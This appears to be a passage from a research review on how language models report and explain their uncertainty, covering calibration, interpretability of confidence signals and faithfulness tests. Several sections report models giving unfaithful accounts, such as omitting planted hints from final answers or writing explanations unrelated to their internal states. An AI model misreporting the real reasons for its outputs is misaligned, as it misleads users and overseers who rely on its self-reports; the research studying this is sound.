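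Training Llama 3.1 8B on long reasoning traces also made it sound less sure. Its decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, although its confidence, judged from hidden states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. The trained model hesitated and corrected itself more often in its writing, which a reader would naturally take for doubt. MetaFaith-style prompts, which improve faithfulness in ordinary models, made almost no difference to it in reasoning models on average. The 2026 paper by Yona, Geva and Matias cites two more hopeful studies of how reasoning models express confidence, so the evidence is mixed.

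### Naming the alternatives

Even if a model accurately reports that it is "about 60% sure", the user doesn't know what makes up the other 40%. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can list the answers it might have given and roughly how likely each one is. Such a summary is hard to score because it has to match a whole collection of answers in both content and proportion.

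They score it with a fill-in-the-blank test:

1. The model answers the same question 50 times.
2. It answers once more, and the researchers hide one word of that answer.
3. A second model, the judge, reads only the summary and gives a probability to each word that could fill the gap.
4. The judge does the same after reading the 50 answers instead of the summary.

If the summary carries the same information as the answers, the judge will give the same probabilities after reading either one. In the paper's illustration, the question is who was Australia's first prime minister, and the hidden word is the surname in "Edmund _ was elected in 1901". The judge gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% after reading the summary, and 78% and 18% after reading the answers. The summary is close, but it makes Deakin sound a little too likely. A summary that mentioned only Barton would have given the judge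 no reason to consider Deakin.

The score is an average over many questions, answers and hidden words:

score = average of W( p(word | summary), p(word | 50 answers) )

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move to turn one set of probabilities into the other, so zero means a perfect match.

The SelfReflect score can detect small faults in a summary. In 93% of comparisons, it rated a good summary above one that was accurate but left out some possibilities. A language model that rated the summaries directly did so in only 47%. People who compared summaries also agreed with the SelfReflect score almost as well as they agreed with one another.

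Kirchhof and colleagues then had models summarise their own possible answers, and compared these summaries with a baseline, the model's plain answer with no alternatives. This baseline is hard to beat because the plain answer is the ideal summary whenever a model would always say the same thing, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half of the questions. The scores below are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

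| Model | Plain answer | Direct request for a summary | Reasoning, then a summary | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Ministral 8B | 107 | 106 | 105 | 100 |

For most models, a direct request made the score worse than the plain answer, and reasoning first made it worse still. Models trained specifically to reason did no better. The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, keeps this conclusion, although in its results three smaller models, including Ministral 8B, improved on the plain answer by a point or two.

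The last column shows that nearly all the models could write a summary that beat the baseline when they could read 20 of their own answers. Qwen2.5 72B did slightly better than people who summarised its answers, scoring 88 against their 90 (lower is better) on a smaller set of questions. But the models couldn't produce the right alternatives without sampling them first. Sampling 20 answers and summarising them took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for a plain answer, which would be acceptable in many applications.

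The summaries that models write without sampling are risky because they look reasonable. When Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers all agreed, its reasoned summary still offered alternatives 67% of the time, compared with 85% when the answers differed. A list of alternatives is therefore only a weak sign that the model would have given different answers, and a user who reads "it could also be Marseille" may be seeing an answer the model would almost never have given. The lists still have some use, since these summaries included the correct answer 74% of the time, against 71% for plain answers and 76% for summaries of samples.

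The experiments used open models from 2024 and 2025, and today's strongest models may do better. SelfReflect also checks only whether a summary captures the answers a model is unsure between. For the Harry Potter question, a summary could score perfectly by giving the British and Australian dates with the right odds, without mentioning that the user hadn't named a country.

### Training a model to report doubt

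Since sampling works, one remedy is to train a model to give the result of sampling without actually sampling. Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *SaySelf*. They sampled several answers to each question, had GPT-4 summarise them, and trained the model to write such summaries itself. They then had a language model rate the results, the same kind of judge that scored 47% in the comparison above. Its ratings can therefore show that the summaries were broadly sensible, but they are little evidence that the summaries listed the right alternatives.

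Kirchhof and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their stricter test. They trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of sampled answers. Its scores improved only on the questions it had trained on, so it had probably memorised the summaries.

Training a model to say how unsure it is has gone better, though one attempt failed first. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) worked with Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its answers. Cacioli had it answer each training question ten times and set a target confidence based on how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. As in the egRUE comparison, Cacioli measured success by how often a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with 50% for chance.

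Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only questions where the most common of the ten answers was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Under this plan the measure fell from 55.4% to 50.9%. The filter had removed nearly every example of low confidence, so the model learned to output 95% confidence for every question. In a second run, which wasn't part of the plan, Cacioli kept all 2,000 questions and the measure rose to 77.4%. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 50.1%.

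The improved model used only two confidence values in practice, 5% and 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time at the lower value and 77% at the higher, so users would do better to read these values as "probably wrong" and "probably right". Its accuracy also fell by about 7.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in the failed run, so the false answers in the second training set can't fully explain the drop.

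The training targets count correct answers, which requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes them as coming from the model's own consistency. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5% even though its answers agreed perfectly. The training therefore taught the model to predict whether it was right. That may be what users want most, but it isn't faithful hedging under the 2024 definition.

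Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, start from how much the answers differ. They sample several answers to each question and compute the entropy over their meanings. Using some questions with known answers, they convert each entropy into a chance of error. Then they train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for stating an uncertainty u close to that target t:

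reward = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

If the target is 0.30 and the model states 0.40, the reward is 0.90. Any stated value within 0.05 of the target gets the maximum reward of 0.95. The model produces its answer beforehand and the training doesn't change that answer, which avoids the loss of accuracy that Cacioli saw.

After training, the average gap between Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 42 percentage points to 7. On school maths problems, which weren't in the training data, it fell from 32 points to 3. The model still had difficulty telling its right answers from its wrong ones on those problems, scoring 67% on Cacioli's measure, up from 54%. Its stated confidence was about right on average but only a modest guide to which answers to check.

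This model also writes some reasoning about its uncertainty before it gives the number. The reward depends only on the number, so the training gave the model no direct incentive to name the real source of its doubt. Showing users that reasoning as the explanation could therefore mislead them.

### When the doubt goes unmentioned

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small models on poor photos, which should be an easy case for reporting doubt because the cause is visible and the user can fix it. He gave the models photos of food with four possible names for each dish, and degraded the photos in six ways, including blur, glare and low light. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 87% and 90% under every condition. In the darkest photos, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing, but its stated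 confidence was still 87%. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a confidence number.

Ferdous concludes that the models have better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects, because the probabilities of the words in their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than the stated numbers did. The title overstates the evidence. Each condition had about 100 photos, and Qwen2-VL made only one mistake on the clean ones, so that result depends on a single photo. The strong-glare photos, with 13 mistakes, give a fairer comparison. On the same measure Cacioli used, word probabilities scored 91% and stated confidence 69%. On the darkest photos, with 78 mistakes, the scores were 62% and 68%, too low for either to be much use. An app that requested a brighter photo only when this model expressed doubt would never request one. Ferdous recommends checking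 the image separately before it reaches the model.

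## What happens inside a language model when it is unsure?

A model's stated confidence often doesn't match the probabilities it assigns to its words, even though both come from the same calculation. To find out why, researchers measure the values the model computes internally, change them, and check how this affects the output.

### Reading and changing internal states

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's internal state, and updates these lists in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, information can reach a token from earlier tokens but never from later ones. After the final layer, the model converts the latest token's state into a probability for each possible next token.

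A linear probe tests whether a model's internal state contains some piece of information, such as whether the model's answer is right. The probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and researchers choose the weights that best predict that information on a set of examples. If the probe also works on new examples, the information is in the state. The model still may not use it, because a probe can pick up a by-product that doesn't affect the output.

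An intervention can show whether the model uses the information. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "soccer". When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "rugby". If the pattern had only recorded a choice made elsewhere, replacing it would not have changed the answer.

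Research on confidence often uses an intervention called steering. Researchers average the model's internal states across high-confidence cases, do the same for low-confidence cases, and subtract the second average from the first. They then add the difference to the state in a new case to push the model towards high confidence, or subtract it to push the model towards low confidence.

### Confidence stored after the answer

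*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Each prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, and then instructions for rating its confidence, which ended in a colon. The model might work out its confidence at the colon, when it has to state it, or it might do so earlier, at the line break, and store the result. The model's internal state at the line break can't depend on the instructions, because they come after it.

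Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, with the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25. At the colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect, so not every disturbance near the answer changes the rating.

The researchers then replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the model could no longer assess the answer. Its confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring only the line break's original state brought back part of the lost confidence, so the line break must carry usable information about confidence. In the reverse test, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced only the line break's state with an average. This partly disrupted the ratings, which shows that the model normally uses the information held there.

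The model's state at the line break might still store the answer itself instead of confidence in it. To check, the researchers swapped this state between questions. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such effect, even though they also brought in content from a different question's answer.

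The last experiments blocked the flow of information between tokens to trace its route. Blocking the colon from the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than a control, so the model wasn't assessing the answer afresh at the colon. With a short prompt, blocking the colon from the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, at earlier layers. With a longer prompt, blocking the colon from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

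Stated confidence also depends on more than how probable the answer's words were. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal state at the line break explained 38%. Intervening at the token just before the answer, whose state determines the answer's first token, did not change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

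That evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. Gemma's stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the average word probability.

The line break played a similar role in tests with other questions, with the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B, and with the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, replacing the line break's state had little effect because the written reasoning also carried information about confidence. The researchers therefore consider the stored signal the main route to stated confidence in these settings, but not the only one.

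### Two partly independent measures

A companion paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 questions with four possible answers each. They recorded the probability of each chosen answer and separately asked the models to rate their confidence. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

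The two measures had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4, so each accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the other. In all four models, each measure helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other. An explanation of why a model stated low confidence may therefore not explain why it declined to answer.

Steering had a large effect on how often Gemma abstained. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. However, the researchers built the steering direction from cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and cases where that preference was weak. The direction may therefore partly represent a preference for answering, which would affect abstention whether or not confidence changed.

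A probe of Gemma's internal state just before it answered explained 58% of the variation in its probability-based confidence and 39% in its verbal confidence. When either measure was predicted from the state, adding the other measure barely improved the prediction. Kumaran and colleagues infer that both measures are incomplete readouts of a richer internal signal. However, two separate signals in the same state could produce the same results, and the paper's own diagram shows one component tied to producing the answer and another tied to evaluating it. The state predicted correctness only modestly. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones 59% of the time, compared with 62% for probability-based confidence.

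The model's state before it answered mattered here but not in the trivia experiments, probably because a multiple-choice prompt contains the possible answers, so the model can evaluate them before it picks one.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the signals behind accuracy and stated confidence in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

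They then compared the two probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles.

Miao and Ungar ran a better test by removing information from the states. When they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. When they removed ten directions that predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%, depending on the layer. The two signals are therefore largely separate, though they overlap somewhat in certain layers.

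They also report that the two signals conflict when a model has to solve a problem and rate its confidence together, an effect they call "reasoning contamination". For this comparison, they built directions by subtracting average states. The cosine between the directions reached +0.26 when the model only had to give a rating and fell as low as −0.63 when it had to do both. But the model was told to give its rating first, and they measured the states before it wrote anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the effect. The +0.26 also shows that the apparent separation depends partly on how researchers construct the directions.

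The accuracy signal can improve stated confidence. Miao and Ungar used the first probe to estimate the chance of a correct answer, then steered the model to state that figure. On maths problems, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 35 percentage points to 3 for Mistral 7B, and from 36 to 11 for Qwen2.5-7B. The models' states therefore contain information about accuracy that is missing from their stated confidence. An app with access to those states could display the probe's estimate without steering the model.

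These results are compatible with the finding that Gemma stores its confidence after answering. That finding concerns what produces the rating, while Miao and Ungar ask whether the rating matches accuracy. A model can accurately report a stored signal even if that signal is a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. Miao and Ungar also built their confidence probe from prompts that asked for a rating without an answer, so there was no answer to evaluate, and their models were much smaller than Gemma 3 27B. To find out how separate the signals are in a larger model, researchers would need to measure both just after it answers.

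### From how unsure to why

A signal can track a model's confidence without encoding why the model is unsure. In the steering and swapping experiments, the researchers sorted cases by confidence, not by cause, so the results could look the same whether the doubt came from an ambiguous question, a missing fact or a difficult calculation. Such a signal would also fit the SelfReflect finding that models couldn't accurately list their alternative answers without sampling them first.

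The U-Space readout is an attempt to identify what kind of doubt a model has. It uses the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens translates an internal state into the words that state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

To build the lens, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in a state at one layer would affect the final layer, at that token and all later ones. They average the result over a thousand varied prompts, which removes much of what is specific to any one prompt. This gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. For a state h, the lens calculates

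word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the model's own table for converting final states into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens also gives each word a direction, which researchers can look for in a state or add to it.

Anthropic illustrates this with a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" inside Claude, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

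The lens covers only words that are single tokens, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and sees it mainly as a source of hypotheses. The review also reports preliminary evidence that Chinese characters for "what does this mean" become active inside the model when it reads ambiguous sentences.

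### The U-Space readout

Braun and colleagues build their readout in four steps:

1. They take 61 words that express doubt and 348 that express certainty from published lists.
2. A small language model sorts both sets into the four categories of ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty, by comparing each word with a one-line definition.
3. The Jacobian lens turns each word into a direction. For each category, the researchers average the directions of the doubt words and subtract the average for the certainty words.
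4. They adjust the four resulting directions so that all are at right angles to one another.

The readout, which the paper calls U-Lens, measures how closely the model's state at each token lines up with each direction. It needs no examples of right and wrong answers, but its categories are only as precise as the word lists. The doubt words for ambiguity include "bizarre" and "unexpected", so a high reading for ambiguity could reflect surprise.

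The method gives each answer a single uncertainty score by multiplying the overall alignment with the four directions at the end of the model's reasoning by the average predictive entropy during the reasoning. Braun and colleagues tested this score on three reasoning models and four sets of questions. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and length alone distinguished right from wrong answers 68.6% of the time, so the table compares answers of similar length. Each figure is how often a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 50% is chance.

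| Basis of the score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of output | 52.1% | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| Average predictive entropy | 66.1% | 68.9% | 62.6% |
| Entropy over meanings of ten sampled answers | 65.8% | 68.6% | 63.5% |
| Four directions alone | 66.3% | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| Four directions and predictive entropy | 68.4% | 71.0% | 68.3% |

The combined score did best on every model and also beat the other methods in the comparison. It adds less than a thousandth of a second per answer, while sampling ten answers took at least 55 seconds in the paper's timing test. The gains are modest. Without the control for length, a method that needs five extra passes through the model did better on Gemma 4 (75.1% against 73.2%).

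These results support the U-Space score as a measure of how unsure a model is. They don't test whether the category names are accurate, because the calculation treats all four directions alike. Swapping the labels "ambiguity" and "incompleteness" would leave every figure in the table unchanged.

The intervention experiments don't show whether the labels are right either. On Qwen3.5, the researchers added one direction at a time to the states of the question's tokens, in 23 of the model's 64 layers. When the addition was large enough, the model hesitated even on simple questions. In another example, they added the ambiguity direction to 50 tokens of the model's reasoning, and its confidence dropped in that passage.

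The directions can therefore affect behaviour, but the lens selects them because they make certain words more likely. Adding a direction built from "ambiguous" and "unclear" should make a model write more doubtfully, even if the model doesn't use that direction when a question is ambiguous. Removing the ambiguity direction in an ambiguous case would be a more specific test. If the labels are right, this should reduce the doubt more than removing the direction for conflicting evidence does.

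### Does it name the right kind of doubt?

For each token, the readout can show each category's share of the doubt. The calculation first scales the four measurements to a fixed overall length, which removes any information about their overall size. Measurements of 0.20, 0.10, 0 and 0 therefore give the same shares as measurements of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0, about 43%, 27%, 15% and 15%. A state that points equally towards certainty along all four directions gets 25% for each category, as does one that points equally towards doubt.

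The shares therefore always describe some mixture of doubts, even when the model is not uncertain. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the shares don't measure how much uncertainty is present. An interface that displayed only the largest share would give a reason for doubt at every token.

The researchers examined cases where they knew the cause of the uncertainty. For each type of problem, they wrote 12 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the problem was present. In one pair testing ambiguity, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64, and the question is how many crates were loaded if "it" was three-quarters full. The clear version replaces "it" with "the morning van". For missing information, one version says that a handling charge was never recorded and the other gives the amount. For conflicting evidence, two records give either different opening balances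 or the same one.

The researchers subtracted the model's average state on clear prompts from its average state on problem prompts, then used the Jacobian lens to find the words closest to the difference. None of the prompts contained the doubt-related words they were looking for. The test used only one model, Qwen3.5. For ambiguous prompts, "ambiguous" ranked second out of 248,320 vocabulary items. For prompts with conflicting evidence, "controversial" ranked second and "contentious" fourth. Random directions didn't match any words as closely, and their nearest matches were meaningless fragments.

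This is the best evidence that a model's internal states reflect the kind of doubt as well as its strength. But the kinds overlapped considerably. The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65 with one another, and "controversial" was among the top 15 words for three of the four categories. The directions in the final readout are at right angles only because the fourth step forces them to be.

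The words from the prompts also don't match the word lists for incompleteness, which matters most to a system that has to request a missing item. Prompts with missing information produced words such as "cannot", "unable" and "impossible", while the readout's incompleteness direction comes from words such as "mysterious", "unexplained" and "unknown". None of that direction's ten most representative words appeared among the top 15 from the prompts. The prompts may have captured the model's inability to finish the calculation rather than the missing information that caused it.

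This test also starts with a known cause and looks at the resulting words, while a user needs the readout to identify the cause from the model's state. The paper doesn't report how often the readout picks the right category in the 48 problem prompts or in any other set of cases with known causes. It gives examples instead, including one prompt written for each of the four categories. In each of these four examples, the researchers mark the highest 10% of readings, so every answer has marked passages whether or not the model is unsure.

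In one of these examples, tickets are half price for passengers under 16, Sam's ticket cost £14, and the model has to give the full fare. The prompt doesn't include Sam's age. Qwen3.5 assumed he was under 16 and answered £28. If the readout could reliably detect that information was missing, an app could ask for Sam's age before showing the answer.

Even then, the readout would give only the category, and another method would have to identify Sam's age as the missing detail. Likewise, the category "conflicting evidence" doesn't show a user which passages disagree. Evidence CLUE is meant to identify those passages.

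## How can anyone test whether the stated reason is the real one?

A sign of conflicting evidence inside a model doesn't show that the model's explanation is accurate. The explanation is usually new text, generated one likely token at a time, and nothing forces it to match whatever raised the model's uncertainty. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that asking for an explanation can change the answer itself, so a model may work differently when it explains than when it only answers.

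Stated reasons are also hard to test because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's doubt the way they can look up a film's release date. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* even questions whether a model's computation follows a single path that a text could describe.

Readers can't tell from the text of an explanation whether it gives the real reason, because a plausible explanation need not be faithful. A doctor may spot a medical mistake that a patient would miss, but even a medically sound account of why a scan is hard to read may have nothing to do with why the model's confidence fell.

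Researchers test an explanation by checking what should happen if it is true. If a model is unsure because two studies disagree, its confidence should change when the studies stop disagreeing.

### Entropy-CCT

Sun and colleagues designed a test of this kind for evidence CLUE, their method for explaining doubt by conflicts in the evidence. They call it Entropy-CCT, after an earlier "correlational counterfactual test" for explanations of answers. It has four steps:

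1. The model reads a claim with its evidence, and the researchers record its predictive entropy.
2. They insert a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, and record the entropy again. The size of the change is the word's impact.
3. The model explains its uncertainty about the altered text, and they record whether the explanation contains the inserted word.
4. After many insertions, they calculate the correlation between impact and mention.

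The idea is that an explanation should mention words that affect the model's uncertainty more often than words that don't. The correlation is

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the average impact of the words mentioned in the explanations, M₀ is the average impact of the words left out, s is the standard deviation of all the impacts, and p is the share of words mentioned. A score of 1 would be perfect, and a score of 0 means that a word's impact is unrelated to whether it is mentioned.

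Suppose researchers make 100 insertions. The explanations mention 30 of the inserted words, which changed the entropy by 0.12 on average. The other 70 changed it by 0.10 on average, and the standard deviation of all 100 changes is 0.10. The correlation is then r = 0.02 / 0.10 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.09.

The real scores are about the same or lower. Sun and colleagues tested three models on 600 claims from each of two datasets, with 12 insertions per claim.

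| Source of the explanation | Health claims | Claims from fact-checking sites |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | −0.03 to −0.11 | −0.08 to −0.13 |
| Evidence CLUE | about 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Evidence CLUE with steering | 0.02 to 0.03 | about 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.10 means that whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variation in the word's impact. In the invented example, if the impacts followed a bell curve, a mentioned word would have a larger impact than an unmentioned one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

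Sun and colleagues describe the result more favourably, saying that each 0.01 in the score adds about one percentage point to the chance that an explanation names an influential word. This holds if half the words count as influential and the explanations mention about half of all the words. A score of 0.10 could then mean that the explanations mention 55% of the influential words and 45% of the others, which would still leave out 45% of the influential words.

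The scores are useful for comparing methods, but they don't justify telling a user that a particular explanation gives the real reason. Plain prompting scored below zero throughout, so its explanations tended to mention the words that mattered less. Evidence CLUE corrected this.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Four of the six scores with steering passed a significance test at the 1% level, but the test treated all 7,200 insertions as independent when each claim is shared by 12 of them. If each group of 12 counted as only one independent observation, even the best score would narrowly miss the 1% level. Sharing a claim could also create a correlation by itself. Almost any insertion may shift the entropy of a borderline claim, and such a claim may also lead the model to write a longer explanation that repeats more of the text. The score would then be positive even if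 the model picked words at random within each claim. Comparing insertions only with others in the same claim would remove this problem.

Small differences between scores deserve even less weight. Sun and colleagues report a score of 0.020 for claims where GPT-4o had mislabelled a pair of spans, against 0.033 overall, and suggest that the wrong labels reduced faithfulness. But that group had at most 21 claims, or 252 insertions, so the margin of error is about ±0.12, much larger than the 0.013 difference between the scores.

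### What the test misses

Entropy-CCT uses the absolute change in entropy, so it treats a word that made the model more sure the same as one that made it less sure. Suppose inserting "reportedly" lowers the entropy from 1.01 to 0.81, and the model writes that "reportedly" made it doubt the evidence. That explanation has the direction backwards, but it still raises the score, because it mentions a word with a large impact. A stricter test would keep the sign of the change and check whether the explanation matches it.

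The test can also miss a change in what the model is uncertain about, because entropy doesn't depend on which label has which probability. If an inserted word shifted the model's uncertainty from "supports" versus "refutes" to "refutes" versus "neutral" without changing the entropy, the test would count the word as having no impact.

The test's most important gap is that it doesn't check the specific reason an explanation gives. An explanation might attribute the drop in confidence to a conflict between two vitamin D studies, but the test inserts random adjectives and measures whether explanations generally mention influential words. That helps in choosing between methods, but it is weak evidence that the conflict lowered the model's confidence.

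According to the thesis, a test that compares a model's answers with its explanations may measure only whether the two are consistent, because it can't show that the same computation produced both. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that removing a comma can change a model's output. Adding a random adverb may therefore change the entropy for reasons that no sensible explanation would mention.

### Other tests

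Four other tests come closer to the stated reason, and each leaves a different question open.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the stated cause and measure confidence again | The doubt depended on it, at least in part | That there were no other causes |
| Plant a known cause | The method can find causes of this kind | That it finds causes nobody planted |
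| Change the model's internal states | A particular signal affects the output | That the explanation describes the signal correctly |
| Have people predict confidence from the explanation | The explanation contains information about the model's behaviour | That it names a cause, not something that merely accompanies one |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common removal tests for attributions. One removes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the prediction falls. The other keeps only those features and measures what is lost. To test explanations of a model's uncertainty, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* replaces features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracks how the uncertainty changes. A faster fall in uncertainty indicates a better attribution.

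For the vitamin D claim, researchers could change "no difference" to "fewer colds" in the second passage. If the entropy then dropped sharply, the conflict was probably a real cause. Editing the phrase isolates the conflict better than deleting the passage, which would also shorten the text and remove the passage's other content.

A failed removal test is harder to interpret. If a third passage also reported no difference, editing the second might barely change the entropy, even though the conflict was real. Or the model may be relying on what it learned in training. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites models that kept predicting a text's sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed it.

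The same difficulty affects the evidence from *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that explanations are less faithful when epistemic uncertainty is high. Removing the features that SHAP had ranked as important hardly changed the most uncertain predictions. But those predictions may have depended on many features at once, in which case removing a few could not have changed them much.

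Researchers can add noise to a chosen feature, as in the tests of attributions and reject options described earlier, to create a known cause they can check explanations against, which they otherwise lack. With language models, they can plant a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" and see whether the explanation mentions its influence. They first have to check that the hint changed the model's behaviour, because an explanation that leaves out a hint with no effect is correct.

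Models often fail this test in the text that users see. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an experiment by Yüksel and colleagues on 12 reasoning models. The models acknowledged planted influences 87.5% of the time in their intermediate reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their final responses. Some omissions may just reflect a short response, but the user still doesn't see the cause.

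Researchers can also do the reverse and change only the wording around a task, not the model's situation. An accurate self-report should then stay the same. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), changing the wording alone changed what models reported about themselves. An explanation such as "I'm uncertain" may therefore depend partly on how the prompt describes the situation.

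Researchers call an explanation simulatable if it helps someone predict what the model will do. The studies of latent CLUE and of confidence scores applied this test by asking people which cases a model would be sure about. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as both a special case of faithfulness and a measure of usefulness.

An explanation can pass the test by helping people predict the model's confidence, even if it names the wrong cause. Suppose rare names make a model unsure, and long questions contain more of them. The explanation "I am less sure about long questions" would pass, but shortening a question without removing the rare names would not raise the model's confidence.

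Studies of models' explanations for their answers have had mixed results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), reading a model's explanation helped other language models predict its behaviour, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit for the two models it tested before they were trained to explain themselves. It examined mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, which may be harder to explain than routine decisions. People who ask why a model is unsure are often dealing with unusual cases too.

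### Right inside, wrong on the page

Changing a model's internal states can show that a signal affects its output, as the steering experiments in the previous section did for stated confidence. But what the model says can be wrong even when the signal is correct. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) produced an extreme case of this in *Decodable but Not Faithful*.

Researchers trained small models to read a piece of code, describe it in prose and then state facts about it in fixed tags, such as how its running time grows. An extra training signal rewarded the models when a simple classifier could read the correct facts from their internal states while they wrote the description. The classifier averaged 98.6% with this signal and 28.6% without it.

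The prose was still wrong. For code that sorts a list by repeatedly finding the smallest item, one model's tags correctly gave a running time that grows with the square of the list's length, but its prose read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a different running time. In a follow-up experiment, the prose gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

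The researchers trained the models on explanations that belonged to other pieces of code, so we should expect a score below chance. The extra signal couldn't repair the prose, even when they made it 10,000 times stronger, because it acted on the models' internal states, not their choice of words. The experiment can't show how often ordinary models have the right information and write something else.

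In a separate artificial task, the researchers replaced the model's internal states for the explanation at an early layer. The claim that followed changed in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the extra training. This shows that the states affected the claim, but it doesn't test whether the explanation's wording was accurate.

A developer who wants to check a model's explanations against its internal states has to compare each explanation with a readout of those states. If the U-Space readout of Braun and colleagues indicated missing information while the model wrote that the question was ambiguous, at least one of the two would be wrong. Agreement would be encouraging, but as evidence it would be only as reliable as the readout's categories.

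### When the answer changes and the text doesn't

Jeripity Venkata tested explanations when a document contradicts what the model learned in training, a common cause of doubt. Eight models answered 200 factual questions, each paired with a document containing a wrong answer. Sometimes the user presented the document as a source they had found, and sometimes the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The models wrote out their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

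In 71 cases, the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under these two prompts, but its reasoning was almost as similar as when it kept the same answer. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the two pieces of reasoning averaged 0.784 when the answers were opposite and 0.817 when they were the same. Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Both times it wrote that Seki was an amateur astronomer who had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar, so a reader could not tell from those facts alone which answer would follow.

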